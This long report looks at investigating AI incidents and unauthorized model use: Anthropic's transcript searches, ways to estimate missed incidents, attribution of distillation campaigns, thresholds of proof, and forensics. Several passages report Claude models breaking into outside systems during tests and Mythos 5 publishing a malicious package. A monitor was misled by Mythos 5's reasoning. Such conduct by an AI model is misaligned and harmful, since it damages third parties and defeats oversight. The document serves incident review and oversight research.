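The first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. Sampling could easily miss an incident that occurred in only one run, as two of these three did.

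None of the three affected organisations had raised the alarm either, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. At Okta, by contrast, customers complained before the company knew it had an intruder. A developer should therefore take complaints seriously but not treat silence from possible victims as evidence that nothing happened.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first used AI agents to search its transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. This search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation. It scanned the missing set and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into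 outside systems in January. Until then, the earliest known incident dated from April.

The mistake was apparently in choosing which transcripts to search, so a better method of reading them would not have helped. The same partner had built the tests in all four incidents, and comparing a complete list of its tests with the transcripts Anthropic had searched could have exposed the gap in July.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, records from training, and logs of subagents (helper agents that work on part of a task). It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

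Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began its wider search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that the search had been needed to find them. The search was useful mainly as evidence that there were few, if any, other serious cases. It did not rule out milder ones. In August, Anthropic had reported that models had used various configuration mistakes in its own test environments, without compromising any outside systems.

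The reasoning in a transcript can mislead an AI model that reviews it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, also an AI model, would have caught the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

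The wider search did find that incident, so its reviewer was not fooled in the same way. But an outsider's prompts could also contain a misleading explanation, such as a claim to be an approved tester. The person or model reviewing the prompts should check any such claim against the account records.

The second report withdrew an early conclusion about what the models believed, and some details changed even after that. On 10 September Anthropic corrected the time the malicious package had been online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems another model had entered from several to one.

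### Estimating what a search missed

Finding the four known incidents again was a small test of the wider search. An investigator can run a larger test by planting test requests, or "seeds", and use the results to estimate how many real requests the search missed.

Suppose a search finds 18 of 20 seeds, along with 45 real unauthorized requests. Its detection rate is about 90%, so the estimated total is 50 real requests (45 / 0.9), including five the search missed. With only 20 seeds, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, which would put the total between about 46 and 66.

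Four seeds are much weaker evidence. A search that detected only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic's four incidents also all came from one partner's tests, and Anthropic knew about them before it began the wider search. The search's detection rate for an unfamiliar kind of incident could be lower.

Seeds test only the routes somebody thinks of. If Okta had planted a download from within a support case, its original search should have found it. Only a planted download from the Files tab would have revealed that the search missed downloads made there.

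Another method is to compare two independent searches. Suppose one team looks for suspicious network addresses and finds 40 unauthorized requests. A second team looks at the text of prompts and finds 50, and 30 requests are on both lists. The second team therefore found 75% of the first team's requests (30 / 40). If it also found 75% of all the unauthorized requests, there are about 67 in total (50 / 0.75):

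estimated total = (found by first team × found by second team) / found by both = (40 × 50) / 30 ≈ 67

The teams found 60 different requests between them (40 + 50 − 30), so about seven are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy cases. Suppose there are 100 unauthorized requests, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard. Each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 42 requests per team. About 33 requests will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 53, and the teams have found 51 between them. They would think the search was nearly complete when they had missed almost half of the requests.

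Requests that neither team could find do not affect the estimate. If another 40 requests went through an endpoint with logging turned off, the estimate would be the same.

An outside reviewer can do the second search. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access, initially for eight weeks, to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. For the comparison to work, the reviewers should not see the developer's list of findings until they have finished their own.

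An investigator can also check a random sample of the records that a search did not return. If none of the *n* sampled records is an unauthorized request, the rule of three gives about 3 / *n* as a reasonable upper limit on the share of unauthorized requests among the records the search missed. If that share is *p*, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 / *n* and is lower still for any larger share.

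With 3,000 records, the limit is 0.1%, which can still allow for many incidents when the total is huge. In Anthropic's wider search, about 472 million transcripts did not go from the first stage to the second. If somebody read 3,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the rule would still allow for about 472,000. There is no reason to think the real number is anywhere near that high, but the sample could not exclude it. Lowering the limit to ten incidents would require reading well over 100 million transcripts, and the reader would have to recognise every incident.

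It is better to look for rare events by sampling the records most likely to contain them. Suppose 20,000 of the remaining transcripts came from the partner whose tests led to all four incidents. If a sample of 3,000 from that group contained no further incidents, the upper limit on incidents in the group would fall to about 20, and a team with AI help could instead read all 20,000. In a case of unauthorized access, the equivalent group would be all the requests made with exposed credentials since they were exposed.

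## How can unauthorized use be attributed to a person or organisation?

To attribute unauthorized use, an investigator has to trace the account to a device, then to the person using the device, that person's employer, and any sponsor of the work. Even a complete list of the outsider's requests is not enough to establish these links. Each one needs its own evidence, so an investigator can identify the correct account and still name the wrong company.

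### From an account to a sponsor

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between attributing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's invented example, an attack on a US defence computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, has taken over Karen's computer from Greece. Two weeks earlier, the group's head had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about a defence site in San Francisco.

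An investigator who relied only on the network address would blame Karen, and one who relied on George's passport might blame China. Even someone who knew all these facts would struggle to say whether Russia was responsible, because the two friends never discussed hacking.

| Step | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The credential in the developer's logs | A thief may be using someone else's credential |
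| Device | Network address, device details, an internet provider's records | The address may belong to a proxy or a hijacked computer |
| Person | Names, email addresses, payment details, interviews | The user may have borrowed or invented an identity |
| Employer | Staff lists, work email, company payments | An employee may have acted alone |
| Sponsor | Instructions, funding, use of the results | An organisation can benefit from work it never asked for |

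Investigators often need outside help to link an IP address to a person. An internet provider may know which subscriber had the address at a given time, but investigators may need a subpoena to get the name. The provider may also have deleted the record, or given many customers the same address.

Attribution becomes less certain with each step from the account to the sponsor. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure of the account, 90% sure of the device, 90% sure of the person, 80% sure of the employer and 60% sure of the sponsor, each time assuming that the earlier steps are right. The chance that the first four are all right is about 62%, and including the sponsor lowers it to about 37%.

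Some evidence, such as payment for the accounts from a company's card, points to an organisation even if nobody knows who typed the prompts.

The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview shows why the last two steps are separate. Bloomberg's source had worked as a contractor for a company, so identifying the source would also identify the company. But nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that the company wanted a Discord group to use the model.

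### How investigators test an attribution

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how the intrusion worked technically, the operational level covers its overall design and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic, because a log can show how someone got in but rarely shows their motive.

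Rid and Buchanan describe an investigation that linked an online name to a military unit. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, found the handle "cpyy" in several coordinated breaches. Registration data connected it to someone named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder called "office", with pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. Hartley used the pictures to find the address, which was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, but staff at two other security firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical about tracing individuals.

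Governments can often go further than companies in attributing intrusions because they have more kinds of evidence. When US officials investigated Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions discovered in 1998, they combined computer records with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

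The sophistication of an operation is much weaker evidence of who was behind it than it used to be. In 2014, Rid and Buchanan argued that Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, was so difficult to build and test that few governments could have done it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, since AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need many skilled people.

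Investigators also tend to find the culprit they expect. To guard against this, analysts compare competing hypotheses by listing the plausible explanations and checking how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help them choose, however striking it is.

US intelligence agencies then report two things separately: how probable a judgment is, and how good the evidence for it is. Under their common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. For the quality of the evidence they use high, moderate and low confidence. The security firm Sophos defines the first two in similar terms:

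- **High confidence** generally means consistent, high-quality information from several sources, with few gaps or assumptions and a low potential for deception.
- **Moderate confidence** generally means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence.

Low confidence usually means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful. Sophos adds that even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong.

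### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Although this case did not involve a restricted model like Mythos, Anthropic faced the same problem of identifying people who were not supposed to be customers.

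| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic said about the accounts | What Anthropic said linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types, using several access routes | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
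| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product roadmap |

MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, was responsible for less than 1%.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions but did not define the term. It also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

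### Coordination, identity and direction

The synchronised traffic and shared payment methods are good evidence that one operation ran the DeepSeek accounts. They do not show who ran that operation, because a reseller's accounts could look much the same.

The prompts are evidence of the users' purpose. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers against a set of criteria. Both produce useful training data. When hundreds of accounts send variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, the sender is probably not an ordinary customer. But many organisations train models, so the prompts alone are not enough to attribute the use to DeepSeek.

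Anthropic identified the companies mainly through request metadata, but did not say which metadata. The strength of the evidence depends on the type. A login from a company's internal network would be strong evidence, while a username that matches a senior employee's public profile is weaker because anyone can copy the name from the profile.

Some matches will also occur by chance. If one in 10,000 innocent accounts matched a profile on an investigator's list, a search of 24,000 accounts would produce about two false matches. Several matches within one cluster would be much harder to dismiss as coincidence, but Anthropic did not publish how many it had found.

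Whether the company directed the work is a further question. For MiniMax, a comparison of competing hypotheses might look like this:

| Evidence | MiniMax directed the work | Employees acted alone | A reseller served unrelated customers | Someone framed MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and infrastructure linked to MiniMax | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits if a forger could copy them |
| Timing that matched the public roadmap | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits, since the roadmap was public |
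| A quick move to the new Claude model | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Over 13 million exchanges | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |

The quick move to the new model hardly helps to choose between the explanations, because most heavy users want the latest model. The volume is more useful. If an exchange cost three cents on average (an invented figure), 13 million would cost $390,000, which is a lot for an employee's side project or an attempt to frame a competitor, although stolen cards and keys would reduce the cost.

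If the metadata are as strong as Anthropic implied, the best explanation is that MiniMax directed the use. Company payments, instructions from managers or training files full of Claude's answers would be more direct evidence. A watermark trace in the finished model would be weaker evidence, since a company can train on marked text it got from someone else. Anthropic later reported that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had used transcripts of Claude conversations bought from data vendors.

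An outsider could check very little of the February case. MiniMax's roadmap was public, but Anthropic did not publish the dates of the traffic, so nobody else could compare the two.

Other AI companies and cloud providers were better able to check the attribution because Anthropic shared technical indicators with them. Their agreement is independent evidence only if they had found and identified the accounts themselves. A company that finds an IP address from Anthropic's list in its own logs may have learned only that people used the same proxy to reach both services.

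### Resellers that mix customers' traffic

Labs can use proxy services that resell access instead of opening their own accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. If a lab sent 30% of such a network's traffic, attributing all the traffic to that lab would more than triple its apparent use. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the traffic in its February figures.

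Its September report describes an actual case of mixing. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had allegedly used, the traffic moved to a second pool of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The investigator has to attribute individual requests rather than whole accounts. This is easier when a lab's prompts contain a recurring pattern. Anthropic said that Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between tags. An investigator could count the requests with that instruction if someone had stored their text.

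The content of a prompt can also point to the wrong person. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Almost 300,000 requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar, and one of the requests it forwarded contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

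The person who wrote that prompt probably thought they were using DeepSeek, but an investigator who read only the prompt might think someone working for the Russian government had secretly gained access to Claude.

Forwarding customer requests is still much better evidence that the company directed the use than a matching username is, because only someone who controls a system that receives those requests can forward them. A service between the customers and Moonshot could in principle have substituted Claude for Moonshot's model, but resellers that swap models usually choose a cheaper one, so Claude would be an odd choice unless the access was stolen.

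Customers could have tested whether Kimi was forwarding their requests to Anthropic by sending Kimi a challenge string and asking Anthropic to search its logs for that string. It is too late to add a string to past requests, but customers who saved their prompts could still ask Anthropic to search whatever text it has kept for distinctive passages from them.

Other evidence in the September report is weaker. Anthropic said that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The service sold access to Anthropic and OpenAI models but not Chinese ones, which Anthropic took as a sign that MiniMax had created it to collect the conversations. But an independent reseller might offer the same selection, because Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly. Company registrations or payment records would be better evidence of ownership, but Anthropic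 published neither.

### Deliberate false trails

A careful intruder can also plant clues. Investigators often use working hours to support an attribution. In a 2014 US indictment of five Chinese army officers, prosecutors noted that the group's systems were active during Shanghai office hours, except at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake, and that language settings and slang are relatively easy to fake too. Even genuine working hours don't identify a location precisely, because Singapore, Manila and Perth share Shanghai's time zone.

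The Cipher Brief explains that a false flag may be meant to weaken public confidence in an attribution, and with it the political will to respond, even if intelligence services can see through the deception.

If someone used a stolen key to access a restricted model through a Shanghai proxy, wrote in Chinese and worked Chinese office hours, those three clues together would deserve little more weight than any one of them, because someone who faked one would probably fake the others. Evidence that only someone with control of the suspect's money or internal systems could produce would deserve much more weight.

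### The Alibaba letter of June 2026

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, in a letter to US senators that Reuters saw. According to the security and law site Lawfare, Anthropic alleges that operators "affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab" used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The word "affiliated" could describe employees, contractors or a reseller that Alibaba had hired.

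Anthropic warned in the letter that such campaigns would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" hacking abilities. It was predicting what those companies could gain from other Claude models. In September, Anthropic said it had not observed distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

The September report raised Alibaba's total to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If it was complete, at least 122 million more must have followed in the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, because Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may have discovered later that more of the earlier traffic came from Alibaba. It did not say which explanation is correct, so the two figures alone are not enough to conclude that the campaign grew.

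In September, Anthropic also gave stronger reasons to think that Alibaba had directed the work. It said that Claude's reasoning had been used to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and that the operators had used Claude to help develop Alibaba's internal infrastructure. An outsider would find it hard to fake work on a company's private systems. Anthropic did not publish the evidence for these claims.

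### OpenAI's claims about DeepSeek

Suspicions about DeepSeek began earlier. According to Just Security, Microsoft observed suspicious use of OpenAI's API in 2024, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, later said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

In a letter of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI described "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding detection, including using third-party services to hide where accounts came from.

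Hidden origins are evidence that someone wanted to avoid being identified. They do not show that it was DeepSeek, and they make it harder to find out who it was.

DeepSeek's own publications are another source of evidence. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the same committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve its R1 model. But "external data" can include AI-generated text that other people have put on the web, so an admission that DeepSeek used external data would not establish that it had used OpenAI's service without permission.

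### Replies and objections

Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic made accusations that named SenseTime.

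The Chinese government has also rejected the American claims. Its embassy in Washington called a White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

These replies do not address the accounts, the metadata or the payment methods. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique, but it objects to fraudulent accounts and a covert campaign. Tian's point about motive is fair. Anthropic already supported restricting chip exports to China, and its February post argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for doing so. This gave it a political interest in the accusation as well as a commercial one.

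Fortune (2026) objected that Anthropic had itself settled a copyright case, and said the boundary between illicit distillation and standard industry practice was blurred. This is a reasonable complaint about consistency, but it is not evidence of who opened the accounts.

The lack of published evidence is a more serious problem. ORF America, a policy institute, considers it valid to criticise an attribution that combines low confidence with a lack of transparency. Anthropic claimed high confidence, but readers could not test that claim. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, said the belief in Chinese distillation was shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

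A developer has some reason to keep its evidence secret, because a lab that learned exactly which metadata identified it could remove that metadata next time. But Anthropic can choose to publish more. Its September report listed web domains, a network address and app names for a network of deceptive dating apps, but it published no comparable list for the distillation cases.

### How much each accuser published

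| Accuser | Date in 2026 | Most specific public details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February | Names DeepSeek and describes hidden account origins |
| Google | February | One attack with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model |
| Anthropic | February | Three companies, with the volume and types of evidence for each, and a sample prompt |
| White House | April | Campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China" |
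| Anthropic | June | Dates, exchanges and accounts for Alibaba |
| Anthropic | September | Seven companies, with volumes or methods for each |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | September | Six companies, with lists of the models they allegedly copied |

The Google figure comes from Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported the White House accusation. Anthropic published the most about how it reached its conclusions, but mostly described its evidence without showing it.

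The joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also extended the attribution to the Chinese government, saying the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies used "likely" as the intelligence directive does, they put the probability at 55% to 80%. Even if the government knew about a campaign, that doesn't mean it ordered or paid for it.

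Five of the six companies in the advisory also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's findings, which it shares with the authorities, so this overlap is weaker corroboration than it looks. The sixth company, StepFun, is not in that report, which suggests the agencies had other sources too. The agencies also said Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, whereas the attempt on Fable that Anthropic described was by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

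Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an attribution better and more credible. The advisory includes a detail that outsiders can check. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so DeepSeek could not have copied the public versions by mid-2025. The agencies may have got the end date wrong or meant later updates to V3.

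## How strong must the evidence be before a developer acts or speaks?

A developer can turn off a suspicious key on evidence that would be far too weak to justify publicly accusing a company. If the suspicion is wrong, the key's owner loses an hour and gets a new key, whereas a false accusation can do lasting damage. The developer therefore needs a different standard of proof for each action, which it can base on how much harm being wrong would cause.

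### Working out a threshold

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to revoke a key, and *p* is the probability that an outsider is using it. Revoking is a mistake if nobody is misusing the key, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Leaving the key on is a mistake if an outsider has it, which has a probability of *p*. The average cost of each choice is:

- revoking: (1 − p) × cost of acting wrongly
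- leaving it on: p × cost of wrongly not acting

These are equal at the following threshold. If *p* is any higher, the developer should revoke:

p = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly not acting)

If leaving an outsider with access to a restricted model is 20 times as harmful as cutting off an innocent user, the threshold for cutting off access is a 1/21, or about 5%, probability that the user is unauthorized. For a public accusation, a false claim might be 20 times as harmful as staying silent about real unauthorized access, which gives a threshold of 20/21, or about 95%. Only the ratio matters, so the developer does not have to measure either harm on its own.

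The costs in this table are invented:

| Act | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn a partner privately | 1 | 40 | 2% |
| Revoke one key | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Confirm access in public | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Name a culprit | 20 | 1 | 95% |

The 80% for public confirmation assumes that the developer has already warned everyone who needs to protect themselves, so waiting costs little.

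In an earlier example, a detector's flag raised the chance of account misuse to about 4%. With these costs, that is enough to ask the partner about the account but not quite enough to revoke the account's key.

The harms also depend on the case. If a partner is using the model to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, an interruption might do 10 units of harm instead of 1, which raises the threshold for revoking access to 33%. The developer can lower the threshold again by giving the partner a replacement key first.

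A public denial needs a threshold too. Suppose a false denial does 20 times as much harm as withholding a true one. The developer should then deny the access only if it is at least 95% sure that none occurred. If it starts with a 50% suspicion of access, and a search that would find 90% of intrusions finds nothing, the suspicion falls to 9%. The developer is then only 91% sure that no access occurred, so it should say which logs it searched and that it found nothing, without claiming that nothing happened.

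In June 2023, the US State Department warned Microsoft of a possible intrusion on weak evidence, while the hacking group Storm-0558 was reading the department's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that reviewed major incidents for the US government, described the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The alerts that State's security team saw on 16 June had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team contacted Microsoft that day. By 19 June, it had established that an intruder had been in six accounts.

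A warning also has to be believable. Microsoft notified victims by text message, email and pop-up, and some told the FBI they had ignored the messages as possible spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email he received looked fraudulent. He changed his password without using its link, and learned from the FBI a month later that someone had broken into his account. A developer that suspects an unauthorized person has a partner's key should phone someone it already knows at the partner.

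### Whose costs count

If the people at risk do not know about the access, silence can do far more harm than the table assumes, and that harm may fall on people other than the developer. Suppose an outsider may have used a restricted model to find flaws in a partner's software. If the suspicion is right, staying silent would do 20 units of harm, 18 of them to the partner and its customers. A mistaken announcement would do 4 units of harm, all to the developer. The developer should speak once the probability that the suspicion is right reaches 4/(4 + 20), or about 17%, if it counts harm to everyone, but it would wait until 4/(4 + 2), or about 67%, if it counted only harm to itself.

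The bias goes the other way with accusations. If a false accusation does 20 units of harm and the accused bears 18 of them, a developer that ignores the accused's share would speak at about 67% confidence instead of 95%. A developer that considers only harm to itself will therefore admit its own failures too slowly and blame others too quickly. The threat of a defamation suit partly corrects the bias toward blaming others, because the developer may have to pay for some of the harm.

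### Keeping evidence usable

A developer that revokes a key may have to prove its case to a court or an outside examiner a year later, after the original logs have expired. It should therefore preserve evidence to the highest standard it might have to meet, even if its first decision requires little proof.

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86, 2006) divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. It advises investigators to prioritize sources by how useful they are likely to be, how soon they could disappear and how much effort they would take to collect. For a restricted model, investigators should usually collect stored prompts with a 30-day limit before billing records, which last much longer.

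The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve digital evidence. "Collecting" means taking a device away, and "acquiring" means copying its data. Investigators of model access mostly make copies, because they can hardly remove a cloud company's servers. The standard expects them to document their work well enough for someone else to repeat it. For an exported log, that means they should:

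- save the exact query, the time, and the name of the person who ran it;
- compute a hash of the file immediately and store the hash somewhere else;
- analyse a copy and leave the original alone;
- record every handover, including who gave the file to whom, when and why.

The chain of custody is the record of handovers, and small mistakes can damage it. An engineer who opens the only export in a spreadsheet and saves it may change the format of every timestamp, and the file will no longer match its hash.

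A matching hash does not show that the export was complete. When Okta's investigators repeated a query after the company's 2023 breach, they got more records because some data had arrived late. The two exports would have had different hashes even if no one had tampered with them, so investigators should keep both and note when they made each one.

### What courts require

In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 901 requires anyone offering a log as evidence to show enough for a jury to find it genuine. Companies often had to send a witness to do this. Since December 2017, two additions to Rule 902 have let a qualified person sign a certificate instead. Under Rule 902(13), the signer certifies that the record came from a system that produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), the signer certifies that a copy matches the original, normally after comparing their hashes. The other side must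 get notice and a fair chance to object.

A certificate establishes only that the record is genuine. The committee that drafted the rule noted that a defendant can still dispute that they put the data on a drive. Similarly, a certified log can prove that a request used an engineer's key without proving that the engineer sent it.

In most US civil cases, the claimant must prove the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning it is more likely true than false. Some civil claims, including fraud in many states, require "clear and convincing" evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that courts generally refuse to express as a number.

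The threshold formula gives 50% when both mistakes are equally bad, which fits the ordinary civil standard of proof. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 18th century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If blaming an innocent person is ten times as bad as missing a guilty one, the formula gives a threshold of 91%.

A high probability of guilt may not be enough to justify accusing someone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Each spectator probably sneaked in, but most people think it would be wrong to hold one liable on that basis alone. Similarly, if 30 of the 40 people who share a login used a restricted model without approval, there is a 75% chance that any one of them did. The developer still needs evidence about the particular person it accuses, such as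 a request sent from that person's laptop.

A developer can go to court before it has all this evidence. Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in the Storm-2139 case and got an early order to seize a website. A judge considering such an order generally asks whether the claimant is likely to win, and the full proof comes later.

### Microsoft's explanation of the Storm-0558 intrusion

Microsoft quickly worked out how Storm-0558 had been reading its victims' email. By 27 June 2023, it had high confidence that the group had stolen a secret signing key that Microsoft's systems used to create valid login tokens, and was using it to forge tokens. Microsoft was much less sure how the group had obtained the key, and drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from theft by an insider to code-breaking with a quantum computer.

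On 6 September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) announced that the technical investigation "has concluded" and offered an explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key. According to the post, a system crashed in April 2021, and the key ended up in the crash dump, a snapshot of the crashed program. The dump was then moved to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 had access through an engineer's account.

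Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the key being stolen from the dump and called this theft the "most probable mechanism". That caveat applied only to the theft. The post presented the key's presence in the dump as a finding of the investigation, and even said that Microsoft had fixed the fault that put it there.

Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and told the board so in November. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it, after the board had questioned it repeatedly.

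Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". It could point out that the number of victims had not changed and that customers did not need to do anything new. The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge the risk of staying with its cloud. The board had the better argument, since a company that doesn't know how a key got out can't tell whether another could get out the same way. A developer that revokes a stolen API key should not tell its partners that it has fixed the cause until it knows how the thief got the key.

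### Oracle's denial

A company can also mislead people with a technically true statement. In March 2025, a hacker published credentials supposedly from Oracle's cloud service. Oracle said they were not associated with Oracle Cloud, but the news site BleepingComputer verified that some of the email addresses and user names were valid, according to Daily Security Review's *Oracle Denies Major Cloud Breach, Confirms Hack of “Obsolete Servers”*.

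Oracle later told customers that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers" that had never been part of OCI, its current cloud platform. Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* called this technically true. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the denial wordplay because, as Techzine explained, Oracle had renamed its older cloud services "Oracle Classic" but still ran them. Oracle had not said whether the two servers belonged to Oracle Classic.

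The claim that the servers were obsolete is also doubtful. Oracle privately told some customers that the hacker had broken into a system last used in 2017, but Computing found that the leaked data included information from late 2024 and from 2025. A source cited by SecurityWeek also dated some of the credentials to 2024.

Oracle's notice added that the passwords were encrypted or hashed, and that the hacker "therefore" could not get into any customer's systems. That conclusion was too strong, because an attacker can sometimes recover a weak password from its hash by trying many guesses. To support it, Oracle would also have needed evidence from customers' login records.

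A developer could make the same kind of statement about a restricted model. "Nobody gained unauthorized access to Mythos 5" would be true if the outsider had used only Mythos Preview. A useful denial names the models, platforms and dates it covers.

### What Anthropic said its models believed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three cases in which its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. It concluded that these were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the internet they could reach was part of a simulation. The evidence for that belief was the models' written reasoning.

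Casar and other members of Congress challenged this inference in a letter to Anthropic on 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They pointed to Anthropic's own research, which found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had run any tests that did not rely on the transcripts.

Anthropic published the results of such tests on 9 September. In one, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run at chosen points after editing the evidence in front of the model. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not change its actions much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another, they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the original had seen, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that they were looking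 at a real system.

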